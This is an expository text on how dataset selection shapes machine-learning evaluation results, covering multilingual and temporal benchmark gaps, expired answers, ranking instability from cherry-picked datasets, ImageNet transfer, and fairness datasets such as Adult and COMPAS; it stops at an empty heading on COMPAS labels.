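Translating the same questions lets researchers compare scores between languages and find gaps that an average would hide. *Global PIQA* (2025) tests everyday common sense, such as which tool would suit a household job. More than 350 researchers in over 65 countries contributed to it. One part has 103 questions, written to depend as little as possible on culture and translated into 131 language varieties. Some models average over 90% across languages, but the best proprietary model scores 68 points lower in its worst language than in its best.

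No score can exceed 100%, so that model scores at most 32% in its worst language. Guessing among the four options would get 25%. This language lowers the 131-language average by only about half a point. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download, averages over 25% lower in the languages of sub-Saharan Africa than in European or East Asian ones.

The other part of *Global PIQA* has 100 original questions in each of 136 language varieties. Native speakers wrote most of the questions without help from a language model, and about 60% of the questions refer to local foods, customs or other cultural details. This part is still a convenience sample in some respects, because the writers were mostly language-technology researchers whom the organisers reached through online communities and personal contacts. The organisers also selected culturally specific questions first, so the mix doesn't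 match what people in each country ask a chatbot.

Many languages are missing from the older benchmarks. *Nsanku* (2026) tests translation for 43 languages of Ghana, of which only Twi had previously appeared in a major multilingual translation benchmark. In speech recognition, *PazaBench* (2026) compares 52 models on 39 African languages, because many existing evaluations report only an overall average or cover only languages with plenty of data.

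These omissions probably inflate scores, because benchmarks are more likely to include languages with more available text, and models tend to handle those languages better. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that every model it tested did better in English than in African languages on average. Among the African languages, results rose with the amount of data. Zulu and Hausa were in the middle, and Wolof was among the weakest. In Meng's terms, a language's inclusion in a benchmark is positively correlated with the model's score in it. An evaluator who adds five more European languages learns little about how models perform in Wolof.

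### Three dates in a dataset

A dataset's release date gives only a rough idea of how old it is. It is more useful to know when its makers collected the inputs, when the reference answers were true, and when somebody decided the task was important enough to test. These dates can be years apart.

Suppose an airline tests a customer-service assistant in 2026 using customer messages from 2021, reference answers based on the refund rules of 2023, and a list of tasks that managers drew up in 2019. Many of the messages are about pandemic travel restrictions, which few passengers now ask about. The assistant loses points when it correctly applies the current refund rules. The test doesn't check whether it can rebook a passenger without human help, because no software at the airline did that in 2019.

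The old messages and task list cause dataset selection bias because they give the wrong weight to different kinds of case. The expired refund rules make the reference answers wrong, which is a labelling error. The airline could correct those answers quickly, but the test would still cover an earlier year's problems.

Tasks can also stay in use for years. PIQA, the English common-sense test that inspired *Global PIQA*, still appeared in Meta's Llama 3 report and Google's Gemma 3 report about five years after it was released.

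#### Splitting data by date

Evaluators usually divide a dataset into training and test items at random, so if the data cover 2015 to 2020, both sets contain items from every year. But a deployed system has to handle cases that arise after its training data end. Evaluators can imitate this by splitting the data by date, training the model on items from before a cut-off, such as the end of 2018, and testing it on later ones.

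Yao, Choi and colleagues released Wild-Time in 2022 to measure how much performance drops when models are tested on data newer than their training data. It consists of five dated datasets: school yearbook portraits, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and research papers. They trained models on the earlier years, then tested them on held-out items from those years and on items from later years. On average, performance was about 20% lower on the later items. They also tried 13 existing methods, including several designed to help models cope with changing data, and none closed the gap.

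TabReD, which Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues released in 2024, applies the same idea to eight tabular datasets from industrial applications. The researchers found that splitting the data by date instead of at random changed both the methods' scores and their rankings. They also found that many popular tabular datasets have no timestamps, so they can't be split by date.

Performance may drop after the cut-off because the model is out of date or because the later cases are harder. If they are harder, a model trained on recent data would also perform poorly on them. An evaluator can check by training a second model on data from the later period and testing it on other cases from that period. Whatever its cause, the drop matters to someone deciding whether to deploy the older model.

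New test sets can also differ from old ones for reasons unrelated to time. The rebuilt ImageNet test set differed from the original even though, as Paullada and colleagues note, its images came from the same period. If the new images had been taken ten years later, researchers could easily have attributed the difference to time.

#### Expired answers

The answers to factual questions can go out of date. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, gives China as the most populous country. The correct answer is now India, so a model that gives that answer is marked wrong.

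Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five popular factual benchmarks for outdated answers. They used a language model to pick out questions whose answers can change, then software to look up the current answers on Wikipedia and the wider web. The table gives the share of these time-sensitive questions for which the benchmark's answer no longer matched the current one in July 2025, and the share for which GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from July 2024, gave the current answer and was marked wrong.

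| Benchmark | Released | Answers that no longer matched | Current answers from GPT-4o-mini marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37.1% | 19.9% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 63.8% | 17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24.2% | 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 36.9% | 23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28.3% | 22.1% |

These are shares of the time-sensitive questions, so the effect on a whole benchmark is smaller. Some of the mismatches are also mistakes by the software. People who checked a sample judged that it had retrieved the right answer about 90% of the time, though they agreed with each other only moderately. The figure for BoolQ is especially hard to believe because its questions have yes-or-no answers, so even random answers would disagree with the benchmark only about half the time.

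BoolQ also supplies a passage with each question, and models agreed with the old answer more often when given the passage. Jiang and colleagues treat this as outdated text misleading the model. But in a test of reading comprehension, the answer in the passage remains correct even after the facts change. It becomes wrong only when someone uses the score as evidence of what the model knows about the world today.

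The oldest benchmarks don't have the most expired answers. Natural Questions is four years older than SelfAware but has a slightly lower rate of expired answers, perhaps because much of SelfAware's material comes from older datasets, including TriviaQA. SelfAware's 2023 release date makes its answers look more recent than they are.

Outdated answers in a benchmark can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 factual questions, and the correct answers to 50 of them have changed since its release. An older model gives the old answer to all 50, and a newer one gives the current answer. On the other 950, the older model gets 760 right and the newer one 779. Scored against the original answers, the older model leads by 810 to 779, but scored against current answers, the newer one leads by 829 to 760.

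| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 950 unchanged questions | 760 | 779 |
| Points for the 50 changed questions, old answers | 50 | 0 |
| **Benchmark score** | **81.0%** | **77.9%** |
| Points for the 50 changed questions, current answers | 0 | 50 |
| **Accuracy today** | **76.0%** | **82.9%** |

The older model scores 3.1 points higher on the benchmark, although the newer one is 6.9 points more accurate today. The differences between real models are less clear-cut, but the penalty also varies between them. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini lost points for giving the current answer on 24.1% of the time-sensitive questions, compared with 9.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model. A model can lose points this way only if it can produce the current answer.

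Benchmark makers can reduce the problem by updating the answers regularly or by putting a date in each question, as in "Which country had the most people in 2020?", so that the answer stays the same. But dated questions also demand more of a model. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) scored eight models on whether they gave the right up-to-date answer, and then on whether they also gave the right time reference. On questions built from Wikipedia, requiring both lowered scores by 21.7% on average, because some correct answers came without the right time reference.

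### When broader coverage changes little

More varied data doesn't always change the result. Shankar and colleagues found that, for some classes, models were about equally confident wherever the photographs came from. Face++ made errors on 0.7% of darker-skinned men's faces and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men's. Only 2.4% of the MMLU questions in Singh and colleagues' sample had answers that could change with time, so outdated answers could move a score on that sample by at most 2.4 points.

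In some of these cases, the correct answer doesn't depend on place or year. A question about anatomy has the same answer in Lagos and Boston, this year and next. Models still do poorly in some languages on *Global PIQA*'s culturally neutral questions, which indicates that translating such a question can make it harder. A gap in scores between languages therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the questions are culturally biased, because the model may be worse at processing some languages.

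The amount of training data probably also matters. Weddings look different from country to country, but a model trained on thousands of wedding images from each may recognise them equally well. This would fit both the results for African languages and the quick improvement in the face programs after 2018, which IBM and Microsoft linked to broader training data. The companies may have changed their methods at the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone.

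Broader coverage can also lower every system's score without changing which is best. All six systems that DeVries and colleagues tested did worse on items from poorer homes. Photographs from rich countries might have been enough for a buyer who only wanted to pick the best of the six, but they would have badly misled a charity that wanted to know whether any of them would work in rural Burkina Faso.

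A small difference in error rates between broad groups can hide a large difference between subgroups. Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 6.0% of lighter-skinned women, but its error rates for darker- and lighter-skinned men were almost the same. An evaluator who tested only men would have concluded that skin type made little difference.

Varied data are also of limited use if nobody reports the results separately for each group. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* tested a program that detects brain bleeds on scans from 44 US states, far more than most of the studies that Kaushal and colleagues reviewed. The paper concludes that the program generalises robustly, which may well be right, since a bleed probably looks much the same in every state. But without figures for each state, a reader can't rule out that the program did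 badly in a few small ones.

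## How the choice of datasets changes which model or method ranks first

The choice of datasets can change which model ranks first only if one model's lead over another varies from dataset to dataset. An error that raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

Suppose a researcher compares a new method with an old one on $n$ datasets of $m$ items each, and averages the improvement. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true improvement across datasets, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the measured improvement across items within a dataset. If the researcher draws the datasets at random, the variance of the average improvement is

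$$\frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nm}$$

Adding more items to each dataset shrinks only the $\sigma^2/(nm)$ term. If $\tau$, the standard deviation between datasets, is 4 percentage points, differences between datasets alone give a standard error of $4/\sqrt{3}$, or 2.3 points, for three datasets and 0.7 points for thirty, however many items each dataset has.

For example, suppose exactly one of the two methods is right on 20% of the items. Then $\sigma$ is about 45 points, and three datasets of 1,000 items each give a total standard error of 2.4 points. Increasing each dataset to 100,000 items would reduce the error only to 2.3 points, while spreading the original 3,000 items over thirty datasets of 100 would reduce it to 1.1. If the new method is really 2 points better on average, it would lose the comparison about 21% of the time with the three original datasets and about 3% with the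 thirty smaller ones.

$\tau$ measures how much the lead varies across datasets. If the lead were the same on easy and hard datasets, $\tau$ would be zero and a single large dataset would be enough to determine the ranking.

### Trying every combination of datasets

Researchers can measure how much a ranking depends on the datasets by testing many methods on many datasets, then recalculating the ranking for each possible subset of the datasets. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) did this in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* with seven classical statistical methods and six neural networks, using 13 datasets from areas such as tourism, road traffic and retail sales. Papers that introduce forecasting methods typically use three to six datasets.

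With a suitable choice of three datasets, 54% of the methods could come first and 92% could come in the top three. With four datasets, the figures fell to 46% and 77%. With six, 77% could still make the top three.

Some methods were much more sensitive to the choice of dataset than others. Two neural networks, TCN and Informer, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. Informer could rank first on a set of five datasets chosen to favor it, and TCN on a set of six. ETS, a classical method that tracks a series' level, trend and seasonal pattern, tied with a neural network called NHITS for the best median rank. ETS's rank varied less, though it still came twelfth on one dataset.

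There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, and a method counts towards the 46% if it ranks first in at least one of those combinations. The figure is therefore the share of methods that a researcher could present as the best by picking datasets to suit them. It doesn't measure how often a researcher who chose datasets honestly would name the wrong method. Roque and colleagues report that going from three datasets to six cuts the chance of wrongly identifying a method as the best by about 40%, but they give this figure only in the abstract, without a calculation.

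In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) found similar effects in collections of tasks that researchers normally report as a single average. SuperGLUE has eight language-understanding tasks, so there are 70 ways to choose four of them. Of the 55 models they compared, six came first on at least one of these subsets, and almost 60 of the 70 top-three rankings were different.

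These counts don't show how often each model won. One model could have come first on 65 of the subsets and five others once each. Many of the 55 models were transformer variants, and it matters little if two nearly equal models swap places. The subsets also overlap, so they aren't 70 independent tests.

Dehghani and colleagues ranked 32 models on each of the 19 tasks in VTAB, a vision benchmark, and compared each ranking with the one based on the overall score. These results are more informative because they compare whole rankings. The measure was Kendall's correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation averaged about 0.60, so a single task typically agreed with the overall score on about 80% of pairs. On some tasks it was negative, meaning the two rankings agreed on fewer than half of the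 pairs.

The way researchers combine scores can also change the ranking. On a set of 46 Atari games, agents do so much better than people on a few games, such as *Atlantis*, that those games dominate the average. Many papers have therefore switched to the median, which ranks the agents differently on the same games. Averaging in effect gives extra weight to the datasets where scores vary most.

### Small and large datasets

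Rankings sometimes change with the datasets in a pattern that a user could act on. In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods for survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure. Researchers had mostly concluded from earlier comparisons that no modern method consistently beats the 1972 Cox model, but those comparisons relied heavily on small datasets and often left out neural networks.

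Dening and colleagues used 49 datasets, ranging from 26 cases to 100,000. A neural network called DeepHit ranked near the bottom on datasets with fewer than 5,000 cases but first on larger ones. A hospital with 800 patient records and an online retailer with 100,000 customers should therefore choose different methods. An average over all 49 datasets would suit the hospital better, because most of the datasets are small or medium-sized. The study concludes that overall rankings describe the collection of datasets, "not … intrinsic properties of the algorithms".

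DeepHit rose in the ranking partly because any method that ran out of time or memory on a large dataset automatically received the worst rank there, which helped the methods that finished. This scoring rule is reasonable for a user with the same computing limits, but a user with more computing power might get a different ranking.

The study also found that differences between datasets explained 67.4% of the variation in the C-index, which measures how well a method predicts who will experience the event sooner. The choice of method, how it was tuned and the measured features of the dataset, such as its size, together explained 23%. A hard dataset can lower every method's score equally, so this variation alone doesn't make rankings unstable. Rankings become unstable because some methods, such as DeepHit, gain more than others from extra data.

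### Deliberate picking and innocent selection

Roque and colleagues use "cherry-picking" for any choice of a few possibly unrepresentative datasets, whether deliberate or random, but the two lead to different errors. A researcher who cherry-picks deliberately looks at the results and reports the datasets on which the new method did well, while one who does it innocently chooses datasets without knowing the results, perhaps because they are free to download or widely used.

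Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018), in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, showed how much deliberately picking datasets can favor one method. They maintain a collection of datasets for classifying time series, such as heartbeats or the outlines of leaves. A standard method gives each new series the label of the most similar series in the training data. They invented a rival method and reported its results on 20 datasets they had picked from the archive. It made fewer errors than the standard method on all 20, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. On one dataset, the error rate fell from 14.8% to 8.0%.

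The new method simply threw away the first quarter of every series. On the full archive of 85 datasets, it won by at least one point on only 19 and lost or drew on the rest. Its losses were generally larger than its wins, and on a dataset of medical images its accuracy fell by 23 points.

Every number in the 20-dataset comparison was correct and reproducible. A simple statistical test would also have supported its conclusion, since a method with an even chance of winning on each dataset would win on all 20 only about once in a million tries. But that test assumes that nobody looked at the results before choosing the datasets.

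In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, Komiyama and Maehara (2018) calculated how easily a researcher can find a dataset that favors a new method by chance. Suppose the new method is no better than the old one on average, and each dataset has a 5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck. If the researcher tries $N$ datasets, the chance that at least one shows such an improvement is $1 - 0.95^N$, which is 64% for 20 datasets.

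Komiyama and Maehara show that a journal can make this problem worse by requiring results on more datasets if researchers still choose which ones to use. Suppose the true improvement follows a normal distribution across datasets, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points. The best third of a large pool will then show an average improvement of about 4.4 points, whether that third contains ten datasets or thirty. Ignoring noise from individual items, the average needed for significance at the 5% level falls from 2.1 points on ten datasets to 1.2 points on thirty.

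The researchers also tried this on 66 real datasets. Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, beat logistic regression, a much simpler method, on most of them. But by reporting only the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression, the researchers could make it appear significantly better (p = 0.0026). They then simulated an inspector who draws five datasets at random from the same 66 and compares the results with the reported ones. The inspector detected the selective reporting in 959 of 1,000 trials.

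Checking whether researchers picked their datasets selectively can't reveal a bias that affects the whole pool. Dau and colleagues acknowledge that their archive leans towards its founder's hobbies, which include insects and arrowheads, and towards data that were easy to make with a cheap scanner or camera. Testing a method on every dataset in the archive rules out selective picking within it, but the archive is still a convenience sample.

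Errors from innocent selection tend to cancel out over many papers if researchers draw their datasets at random, but not if a whole field shares a few datasets that favour one kind of method. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, may have favoured transformers in this way. Seven of its eight tasks require a model to compare two or more pieces of text, which suits transformers. They argue that other, equally plausible tasks might have encouraged researchers to develop different designs.

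Readers usually can't tell which kind of selection they are looking at. Dau and colleagues quote papers that tested on 11, 22 or 48 datasets from their archive without explaining the choice, and they stress that they aren't accusing anyone of dishonesty. They praise another paper, which explained that it used 17 datasets because its method was slow and those datasets had few cases. That reason doesn't depend on the results, although the method might still do worse on larger datasets.

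#### Published win rates

If researchers tend to report favourable datasets, new methods should win more often in papers that use only a few datasets. Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, looked for this pattern in 28 papers on methods for choosing which columns of a dataset to keep. For each paper that compared a new method with older ones, they calculated the new method's win rate, the share of the reported datasets on which it beat every older method.

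In papers from before 2010, the average win rate was 100%, on an average of 3.4 datasets. In the 2010s it was 75.7% on 6.9 datasets, and in the 2020s it was 68.5% on 11 datasets. Across the papers, the numbers of datasets, competing methods and new methods together explained a third of the variation in win rates.

This is only weak evidence of picking, because the average number of rivals also rose, from 2.6 to 7.7, and beating more rivals is harder. A method no better than its rivals would beat one rival half the time, but would beat seven at once only one time in eight. Early methods may also have faced weaker competition. Using more datasets does not automatically lower the win rate, which is a share of the datasets, so a fall in win rates as datasets increase is consistent with picking. But with so few papers and such closely linked trends, it is hard to separate the causes.

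### Rankings that held on new data

Other experiments suggest that rankings are much more stable than this. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, accuracy fell on the rebuilt test set, but the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, ranked 64th on both test sets. A model called ResNet-152 came 21st on both. The accuracies closely followed a straight line:

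$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

If every model were exactly on this line, the ranking would be the same on both sets, and a 5-point lead on the old set would become a lead of about 5.6 points on the new one. Real models deviate slightly from the line, which changes the ranking only when their scores are close. The model in first place on the old set, with 82.9%, fell to third on the new one, and the model in fourth, with 82.5%, rose to first. Both scored 72.2% on the new set, rounded to one decimal place.

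The rebuilt test set was meant to resemble the original, so it is a mild test of whether rankings carry over. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) ran a much harsher test, using a dataset they made as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different from it. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, they filled it with noisy web-crawled data. They then trained the main model designs from the ImageNet era on it from scratch. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by a similar relative amount.

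Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the comparison covered six designs. Six designs can be ordered in 720 ways, so an exact match in ranking is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But these were landmark designs, chosen because they had clearly improved on earlier ones. The result is therefore good evidence that large improvements on ImageNet were real, but weaker evidence about how two models half a point apart would rank.

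The Max Planck Institute concludes from results like these that model rankings, rather than the scores themselves, are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". On this view, a benchmark doesn't need to resemble the situations where models are used, as long as it ranks them correctly.

### ImageNet models on practical problems

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested this view in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, using images that people had collected to solve practical problems. They took 19 models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, trained each further on six practical datasets, and tuned them extensively. The slope in the table is the number of points gained on the practical dataset for each extra point on ImageNet, among models that scored above 70% on ImageNet.

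| Practical dataset | Slope | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Eye damage from diabetes | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 |

On four of the six datasets, the slope was below 0.05, so a 10-point gain on ImageNet corresponded to a gain of less than half a point on those datasets. The camera-trap result was less surprising, because ImageNet includes many kinds of animals.

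A flat slope could mean that the practical problem is too easy. Almost any decent ImageNet model gets 99% on MNIST's handwritten digits, so a better one has no room to improve. Fang and colleagues therefore chose four datasets from Kaggle competitions, where the winning entries show what is possible. On the eye-damage dataset, the winner scored 0.936 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the clinicians. With larger images, extra data and more varied training pictures, an older and smaller model called ResNet-50 reached 0.896. ResNet-152, a deeper version that does better on ImageNet, reached 0.890 with the same changes, so the better ImageNet design didn't close the remaining gap to the winner.

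In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues found that ImageNet rankings carried over almost perfectly to 12 other image datasets. Fang and colleagues later checked where those 12 came from. All of them consisted of images from the web, often collected through keyword searches on the same sites. The datasets covered different subjects, such as food, birds and cars, but their similar origin made agreement between them weaker evidence than it seemed.

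### When a lead carries over

These findings are compatible because rankings stay the same across datasets when the differences between models are similar on all of them. Whether a ranking holds depends on how large a model's average lead is compared with $\tau$, the amount by which the lead varies across datasets. The table shows how often the better of two models would lose if $\tau$ were 4 points, the leads were normally distributed, and the evaluator drew the datasets at random, with plenty of items in each.

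| True average lead | Loses on one dataset | Loses on the average of 3 | Loses on the average of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 4 points | 16% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 1 point | 40% | 33% | 9% |

The experiments that found stable rankings mostly compared models with very different accuracy. On the original ImageNet test set, AlexNet scored 56.5% and the best model scored 82.9%. Few changes of dataset could reverse a gap of more than 26 points. Fang and colleagues' data fit this explanation too. Across all 19 models, higher ImageNet scores seemed to go with better results on the practical datasets, but the link became much weaker when they left out the models that scored below 70% on ImageNet.

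Model rankings can change even when the test images stay the same. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) relabelled ImageNet's test images more carefully and scored the models again. Among the weaker half of the models, each extra point on the old labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones. Among the best models, the link was weaker. Models with similar scores can swap places because of small quirks in the labels, so it isn't surprising that they also do so on different datasets.

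The source of the images probably matters as well as the distance between models, because Kornblith and colleagues found consistent gains on web images for a similar range of models. The amount of training data may also matter. ImageNot matches ImageNet's scale, while the practical datasets had between about 2,900 and 46,000 training images. If some designs need more data than others, as DeepHit does in survival analysis, their lead will shrink or disappear on small datasets.

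It is harder to say whether pretraining matters. ImageNot's models were trained from scratch, while Fang and colleagues' models were pretrained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues cite a study of 500 network designs by Tuggener and others, which found that ImageNet accuracy predicted performance on other datasets poorly when the networks were trained from scratch and better when they were pretrained on ImageNet. The contrast between ImageNot and Fang and colleagues' study would suggest the opposite.

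A model's lead is most likely to carry over to new datasets when the model has a general advantage. A model that has learned from much more data, or that trains more reliably, will probably do better on almost everything. The lead is less likely to carry over when the methods make different assumptions. A forecasting method built around seasonal patterns should do well on monthly tourism figures, but that design gives it no advantage on a series without seasons. The lead is also less likely to carry over when the new datasets differ from the old ones in something that affects the methods unequally, such as the number of training cases.

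The number of models compared also affects how reliable a ranking is. The table compares two models, but a leaderboard may have fifty, with many at the top within a point of each other. Even if the best model is likely to beat any single rival on a few datasets, it is much less likely to beat all of them. First place, which gets the most attention, is therefore usually the least reliable part of a ranking.

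How much the choice of benchmark matters depends on the decision. A researcher can use almost any large benchmark to tell whether the field has advanced in ten years. But a company choosing between two leading models released in the same month can't rely on just any benchmark, because the lead may be only a point or two and may reverse on the company's own cases. If the difference is just as small on those cases, choosing the wrong model will matter little. The serious mistake is to choose a model that leads slightly on the benchmark but performs much worse in use, and a company can detect that gap only by testing both models on cases like its own.

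## How the choice of datasets changes findings about fairness

Researchers who study fairness mostly compare fairness interventions, which are methods for reducing differences in how a model treats groups of people. A paper that proposes an intervention usually reports how much it reduces disparity and how much it lowers accuracy. Both results depend on the dataset, and much of the field has tested its methods on the same three datasets.

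### Three measures of fairness

*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports that computer scientists have proposed more than 20 measures of fairness. An example helps explain three of the most common. Suppose a lender's model decides whether to approve loans for 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
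| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay and approved | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Would not repay | 50 | 80 |
| Would not repay but approved | 10 (20%) | 8 (10%) |
| **All approved** | **50 (50%)** | **24 (24%)** |

- **Demographic parity** requires the same approval rate in both groups. The model misses it by 26 points.
- **Equal opportunity** requires the same approval rate among people who would repay, known as the true positive rate. The model satisfies it, at 80% in each group.
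- **Equalized odds** requires equal true positive rates and also equal false positive rates, meaning the same approval rate among people who would not repay. The model misses it by 10 points.

The base rate is the share of a group with the favourable outcome, here 50% in group A and 20% in group B. If a group has base rate $p$, and the model has true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$, it approves a share $tp + f(1-p)$ of the group. When a model satisfies equalized odds, $t$ and $f$ are the same for both groups, and the gap in approval rates is

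$$(t - f)(p_A - p_B)$$

If a model had a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, and the groups' base rates differed by 0.3, their rates of positive predictions would differ by (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.3, or 18 percentage points. On a dataset where the two groups had equal base rates, that gap would be zero. So whether a model looks fair by one measure and unfair by another depends partly on the dataset's base rates.

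### Adult, COMPAS and German Credit

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles on fairness published between 2014 and mid-2021. It documented 226 datasets, more than 100 of which appeared only once. The three most popular were Adult (118 uses), COMPAS (81) and German Credit (35).

Adult describes 48,842 people who answered a US Census Bureau survey in 1994, and the task is to predict whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS is named after a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compiled the data on defendants from a single Florida county in 2016 to investigate racial bias in the tool. German Credit covers 1,000 people who borrowed from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, and the task is to predict who repaid on time.

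These datasets remain popular. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 studies from software engineering and found that 48 used Adult, 37 used German Credit and 30 used COMPAS. The totals combine several years of research, so they can't show whether use has begun to fall.

Fabris and colleagues attribute the three datasets' popularity to their use in influential early papers, after which other researchers needed them for comparison. The datasets also record attributes such as race or age, and their base rates differ between groups, so there is usually a disparity for a new method to reduce. Researchers would learn little from testing such a method on data without a disparity, but a lender or an employer may well have data like that.

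Many researchers use the German Credit dataset to compare men and women. But one code in the data covers both women who are married, separated or divorced and men who are single, so researchers can't tell the sex of borrowers with that code. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) found in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* that 10 of 22 publications using the dataset reported extracting sex or gender from it anyway, so the disparities they measured were not between men and women.

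### Moving Adult's income threshold

The flaws of the Adult dataset are less obvious. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found that more than 300 papers on fairness had used it, and they examined how its $50,000 income threshold affects results. Median income in the United States was $26,000 in 1994, and the threshold was at the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women.

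Almost all the Black people and women in the dataset therefore fall below the threshold, which makes their outcomes easy to predict. A standard logistic regression correctly classifies 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. A reader might conclude that the model works especially well for those groups, which would be unusual.

But a program that answered "below $50,000" every time would be right for about 76% of people overall, 88% of Black people and 89% of women. The regression improves on that by about 9 percentage points overall and by less than 4 for each of those two groups. Its high accuracy on Black people and women mostly reflects how few of them earned over $50,000.

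To see what other thresholds would show, Ding and colleagues needed people's actual incomes, which Adult doesn't include. They traced the dataset to its source, a 1994 supplement to the Current Population Survey, and rebuilt a slightly larger version with 49,531 people. They then moved the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000, training a new model at each step and applying three well-known interventions:

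- Learning Fair Representations (LFR) re-encodes the data before training, so that the model's predictions will come closer to demographic parity.
- A second method adds a fairness constraint during training.
- A third, post-processing, leaves the trained model alone and adjusts the cut-off score for each group.

Accuracy, the size of the disparities, and the accuracy lost by removing them all varied substantially with the income threshold. Achieving demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more with the threshold near $25,000 than near $50,000. A researcher who used only the original threshold would have concluded that fairness required a smaller loss of accuracy than it did across most of the income range around the median.

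Base rates help explain the difference in lost accuracy. Suppose a model predicts income perfectly for two groups of 100 people. If 60 people in one group and 35 in the other earn more than a moderate threshold, the model must get 25 of the 200 people wrong to reach demographic parity, which lowers its accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. If incomes stay the same but the threshold is raised so that only 24 and 11 people pass, the model needs 13 errors, which lower its accuracy by 6.5 points.

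The threshold also changed the trade-off between the measures. When the second method enforced demographic parity during training, the violation of equal opportunity grew steadily with the threshold. At high thresholds, so few people had the favourable outcome that the confidence intervals for equal opportunity became very wide, which made the methods hard to compare.

### Results across states and years

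Ding and colleagues also built replacements for Adult from the American Community Survey, a much larger census survey that reaches about 3.5 million households a year. Their software package, folktables, offers five tasks: predicting income, employment, public health insurance, a recent change of address, and a commute longer than 20 minutes. Each task comes in 255 versions, one for each year from 2014 to 2018 in each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico.

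On the income task, the same intervention had very different effects in different states. LFR reduced the violation of demographic parity by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Post-processing reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. When the researchers trained a model in one state and tested it in the rest, accuracy and fairness could each rise or fall. A model that satisfied demographic parity in its training state often violated it in others.

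An intervention's results can also depend on whether researchers apply it once to the whole country or separately in each state. In the table, the gap is the share of white people the model predicts will earn over $50,000 minus the corresponding share of Black people.

| Method | One national model: accuracy | One national model: gap | Separate state models: accuracy | Separate state models: gap |
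|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| LFR | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Post-processing | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

Nationally, LFR lowered accuracy by 3 points and closed only about 1 point of the gap, while post-processing closed nearly all of it and lowered accuracy slightly less. Both methods were more accurate when applied state by state. Gaps may remain within individual states, however, because the figures combine all states, and opposite gaps in different states can offset each other.

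Fairness varied less over time than across states. Models trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate on each later year up to 2018, but their violation of demographic parity stayed almost constant, with or without a fairness intervention. Ding and colleagues do not explain why time mattered less than location. The four-year period was also short and included no recession or pandemic.

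"Retiring Adult" also compared its rebuilt 1994 data with a 2018 income task that covers about 1.6 million people. The gap in true positive rates between white and Black people was 11.5 points in 1994 and 14.8 points in 2018, so it had not shrunk after 24 years, even with a much larger dataset. But both tasks use a $50,000 threshold, and wages had risen. Always guessing "below" is right for about 63% of people in the 2018 task, compared with 76% in Adult. Because the threshold strongly affected the 1994 results, some of the increase in the gap may come from its lower position in the 2018 income distribution.

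More data seemed to help the face programs in *Gender Shades*. Ding and colleagues explain the contrast with income prediction by noting that a good enough model could label every face correctly, whereas age, education and occupation don't determine anyone's income. Some errors in predicting income are therefore unavoidable, and someone has to decide how to distribute them among groups.

### What the COMPAS labels record

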